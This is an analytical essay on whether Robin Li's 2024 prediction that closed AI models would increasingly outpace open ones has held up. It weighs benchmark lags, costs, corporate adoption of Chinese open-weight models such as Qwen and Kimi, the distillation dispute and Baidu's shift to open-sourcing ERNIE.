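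Li's one concession, made in July and again in September, was that open models were valuable for research and teaching, because people who want to know how a model works need to look inside it. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the Chinese government, had proposed a similar division at a panel in Beijing in March (translated in Bit Wise, 2024, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*). Xue favoured openness in basic research and closed development for products, but he wanted the balance to favour open source more than Li did, with large companies making their profits on applications. Li should have found this hard to reject, because he said in Shanghai that a foundation model without applications was worthless (一文不值). If the value is in the applications, a company gives up less by publishing the model.

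Yang Zhilin agreed with Li most fully, and had made much the same case six weeks before Li's April speech. On 29 February he told Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News that open models were behind and that this didn't look temporary. He expected talent and capital to gather at closed companies. He also said that open development was "still centralized" and that many outside contributions had never been tested with serious computing power. Yang's company, Moonshot, was selling a closed product at the time, so he and Li had the same commercial interest.

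Yang added a reason that Robin Li had not given. He said it would be unreasonable for a company with the leading model to give it away, so companies that open their models tend to be behind. Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance, made the same argument at the Beijing panel. He said the best company "will definitely not open source" and the second won't either if it wants to catch the first, but the third or fourth might.

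This is a better argument for a closed lead than most of Robin Li's, because it doesn't assume that open models are inherently worse. It doesn't show how large the lead will be. It also implies that Chinese companies had a motive to publish their weights, since all of them were behind OpenAI in 2024. Moonshot and Baidu both later published theirs.

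## What happened to the closed-model claim after DeepSeek and Qwen?

The best closed models are still ahead in December 2026, as Li predicted, but the gap has shrunk since he said it would grow. Most estimates for 2026 put the best open models four to eight months behind. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. Within China, open models have caught up with closed ones, including Baidu's ERNIE, and Baidu has published the weights of some of its own models.

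### DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, both with downloadable weights. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure left out earlier research and trial runs.

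R1 is V3 with further training to reason through a problem before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. OpenAI had first shown o1 only four months before R1's release. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

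In *Are Open Models Catching Up* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is an exaggeration, since Baidu put R1 into its search engine within weeks of its release. But they think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

Alibaba's Qwen spread more widely. By April 2025 Alibaba counted more than 300 million downloads and 100,000 models that other developers had derived from it. Its best models have not always been open, though. Epoch AI lists a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 as open, but lists the larger Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through Alibaba's paid interface. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, which the investor Tunguz counted among that summer's open releases.

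Meta, the maker of Llama, went further in the same direction. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as closed. Both cases fit what ByteDance's Li Hang has argued, that companies near the front keep their models closed. Moonshot is the counterexample, because it was selling a closed product in 2024 and has since published some of the strongest open models.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

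Moonshot followed on 16 July with Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July. K3 went straight to first place in front-end coding on Arena, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 while costing 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (2026) quotes Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who said it might be the biggest release of the year, and the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response an overreaction.

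Arena ranks models by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which they prefer. In front-end coding, the answers are web pages and other user interfaces, and people can quickly judge whether these look good and work. First place there is a real achievement in that one skill, but it is little evidence that the model could repair a large program or carry out a long piece of research.

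In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models. In their simulated attack on a company network, where each step depends on earlier ones, K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

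### How far behind are open models?

A lag in months is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that equals it. Deciding which models are equal is difficult because they have different strengths.

CAISI gives models many tasks in software, science, mathematics and hacking. It estimates how hard each task is and how capable each model is based on which tasks the models solve. A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-rated model solves a task half the time (odds of one to one), the higher-rated model solves it about 91 percent of the time (odds of ten to one).

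Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparisons between individual models are rough. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). That would put it five to eight months behind. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released the same week.

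CAISI estimates longer lags. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

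GLM-5.2's results show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, it scored 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Training on public questions may not explain all of the difference between the two gaps, because PortBench may also be harder, which would spread the scores out. Li was right when he told his staff in 2024 that test scores made models look closer than they were.

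The most recent broad comparison comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. On 27 October it replaced much of its main index, and private questions or hidden answers now carry 60 percent of the weight. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, which leads the new one with 58.

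The 12-point gap counts Moonshot's K3.1 Pro as an open model, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights and had said it would do so by 4 November, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. K3.1 Pro did take first place on one of the nine tests, which has models work in a command line.

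All of this supports Li's basic claim that closed models would stay ahead, but the leading ones are American. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average.

### Did the gap widen?

Li predicted that open models would "increasingly lag behind", but the gap narrowed for at least a year and a half. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag fell from about a year in late 2024 to three months in October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, which measures hacking ability, estimated a lag of six to ten months at the start of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

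Since October 2025, it has been less clear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change from three months to four as a slight widening, but one month is weak evidence when error ranges are as large as K2.6's. Epoch AI's separate estimate for hacking in October 2026 was six to seven months. The jump from 3 points to 12 at Artificial Analysis is not evidence of a trend, because the tests changed and the models did not, but it suggests that the old index had understated the gap.

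A steady lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability, because four months of progress is worth more if closed models improve faster than before. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well to long tasks. The UK institute found that, on long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it, a larger gap than on short tasks. This weakness could matter more as AI takes on longer work. Li may yet be right about the direction, but his forecast failed over the period in which most people would have checked it.

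### ERNIE and the other Chinese models

In April 2024 Li also said that the best models in China were closed, meaning ERNIE above all. This claim has proved less accurate than his claim about closed models worldwide.

Baidu introduced ERNIE 5.0 in November 2025 as a closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters. In Baidu's own tests, it was comparable to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it fell short of expectations, matching the best models on some tasks involving images but ranking behind the closed Qwen3-Max and the open Kimi K2 Thinking on leaderboards such as Arena's.

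Epoch AI's scores show no lead for China's closed models, though they leave out ByteDance's. In autumn 2025, the closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9, while the open Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 145.6 and 146.5. The following spring, the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1. These differences are well within the margins of error.

ERNIE had been losing ground before that. In February 2025, *The Information* reported that Apple had struggled to get Baidu's model to work on iPhones and was considering Alibaba instead (cited in Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*).

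### Size and cost

Li's July 2024 claim that a closed model beats an open one of the same size is hard to test on American models because their makers rarely disclose model sizes. The evidence from Chinese models is against him. ERNIE 5.0 has more than twice as many parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max also has a trillion, and it scored no better on Epoch AI's index than the company's open model with 235 billion. But the smaller model was trained to reason at length, and Epoch AI tested Qwen3-Max without extended reasoning, so the comparison favors the open model.

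Neither open nor closed models have a general cost advantage. Bank of America analysts cited by O'Brien say Kimi K3 is the most expensive Chinese model yet but half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open model was about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2, and that DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90 percent cheaper. American hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together now run Kimi and GLM for many customers at once, so Li's argument about idle chips no longer distinguishes open models from closed ones.

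These are prices per token, and a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts to finish a job. Artificial Analysis measures the cost of a whole task. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 a task and scored 35, a higher score than any open model with published weights reached at full effort. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 a task. A company that wants cheap AI therefore has good closed options too. Li was right that models that are free to download still cost money to run, but wrong to treat low cost as a property of closed models.

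### Who uses open models, and who gets paid?

In September 2024 Li told staff that open models had no advantage in commercial use. Two years later, large American companies were choosing Chinese open models. The Republican chairmen of two US House committees investigated why and published their findings on 20 November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists low cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance as reasons, and says that no American open model competes at that price and quality.

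Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. These models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, has acknowledged building one of its top products on Kimi K2.5.

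*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen see this as a danger and compare it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They also recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their political purpose is plain, but the companies' own figures are good evidence of use. Fu Sheng had argued in 2024 that open models were good enough for many business tasks, and Airbnb's customer support is one such task.

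The same investigation supports Li on revenue. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, whereas Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. The figures are from different dates, but the gap is too large for that to affect the comparison.

Li expected a lack of revenue to leave open developers short of chips and talent, but so far it has not. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Private investors have also backed them heavily. Z.ai was valued at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by July.

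Money may still explain why closed models lead. In January 2026, senior figures from several Chinese AI companies met at a Beijing summit. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance of China leading the next major advance at no more than 20 percent, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). He and others argued that American companies could use huge amounts of computing power for research that might fail, while Chinese companies needed most of theirs to serve customers.

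Some developers of open models are also starting to charge. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. If such terms spread, the largest users of open models will pay the developers much as customers of closed models do.

### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials say Chinese developers kept up partly by copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same accusation against Moonshot after K3 appeared. Beijing calls the claims "groundless".

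Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, and the American government has a strategic one. The Decoder thinks K3's poor hacking results lend it some support. The results are weak evidence, because a company concentrating on other skills might also neglect hacking.

If the distillation accusation is true, it supports Li's prediction that closed models will stay ahead, since a developer that learns from a rival's answers will usually come second. It weakens his other prediction, because each improvement in the closed models would also improve the answers available to copy, which tends to hold the gap steady. Distillation can't explain everything, since answers alone would not have given DeepSeek the design that made V3 cheap to train and run.

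### Baidu changes course

Li began to revise his position three weeks after R1 came out. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 11 February 2025, he said that open models had gained ground by speeding up adoption. He still defended heavy spending, saying that a developer might find a "shortcut" that trains a model for $6 million, but only after spending billions to learn which way was right (Fan, 2025, *No time for domestic AI to rest on laurels*). This is a fair point about DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, which excluded earlier research. But when a developer publishes its findings, the next one does not have to pay for the same research again.

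A week later Baidu told investors that it would open-source ERNIE 4.5, its best model. Robin Li said the company had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", because people try an open model out of curiosity. He also attributed the decision to "deep confidence in our technology leadership" (Li Dan, 2025, *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5*). In 2024 he had said that one more open model from Baidu would make little difference, and he did not explain what had changed his mind beyond DeepSeek's success.

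Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 and a reasoning model, ERNIE X1, in March and made its chatbot free at once, weeks ahead of schedule. By then chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot had become more popular than Baidu's, Fortune reports, and developers abroad paid more attention to Qwen and DeepSeek. Baidu therefore had more to gain from wide use of its models than from protecting a lead.

At Baidu's Create conference on 25 April, Li praised DeepSeek for advancing AI applications but called its model "slow and expensive". He said it handled only text and too often made things up. Chang and Chen report in *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model* that Baidu was charging 3.2 yuan per million output tokens for ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, which it said was 40 percent of DeepSeek V3's price, and that its new reasoning model cost about a quarter as much as R1. These criticisms of one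 company's product and prices did not revive Li's case against open models, and Baidu was about to publish an open model itself.

Baidu released the ERNIE 4.5 family on 30 June 2025, in ten versions of up to 424 billion parameters. In November it published another small model in the family, which reads images and video, under a licence that allows commercial use. ERNIE 5.0, introduced at about the same time, stayed closed and cost $3.40 per million output tokens. At Create in 2024 Li had told developers to pay for small models cut down from a closed flagship, but by the end of 2025 Baidu was giving small models away and charging for the flagship.
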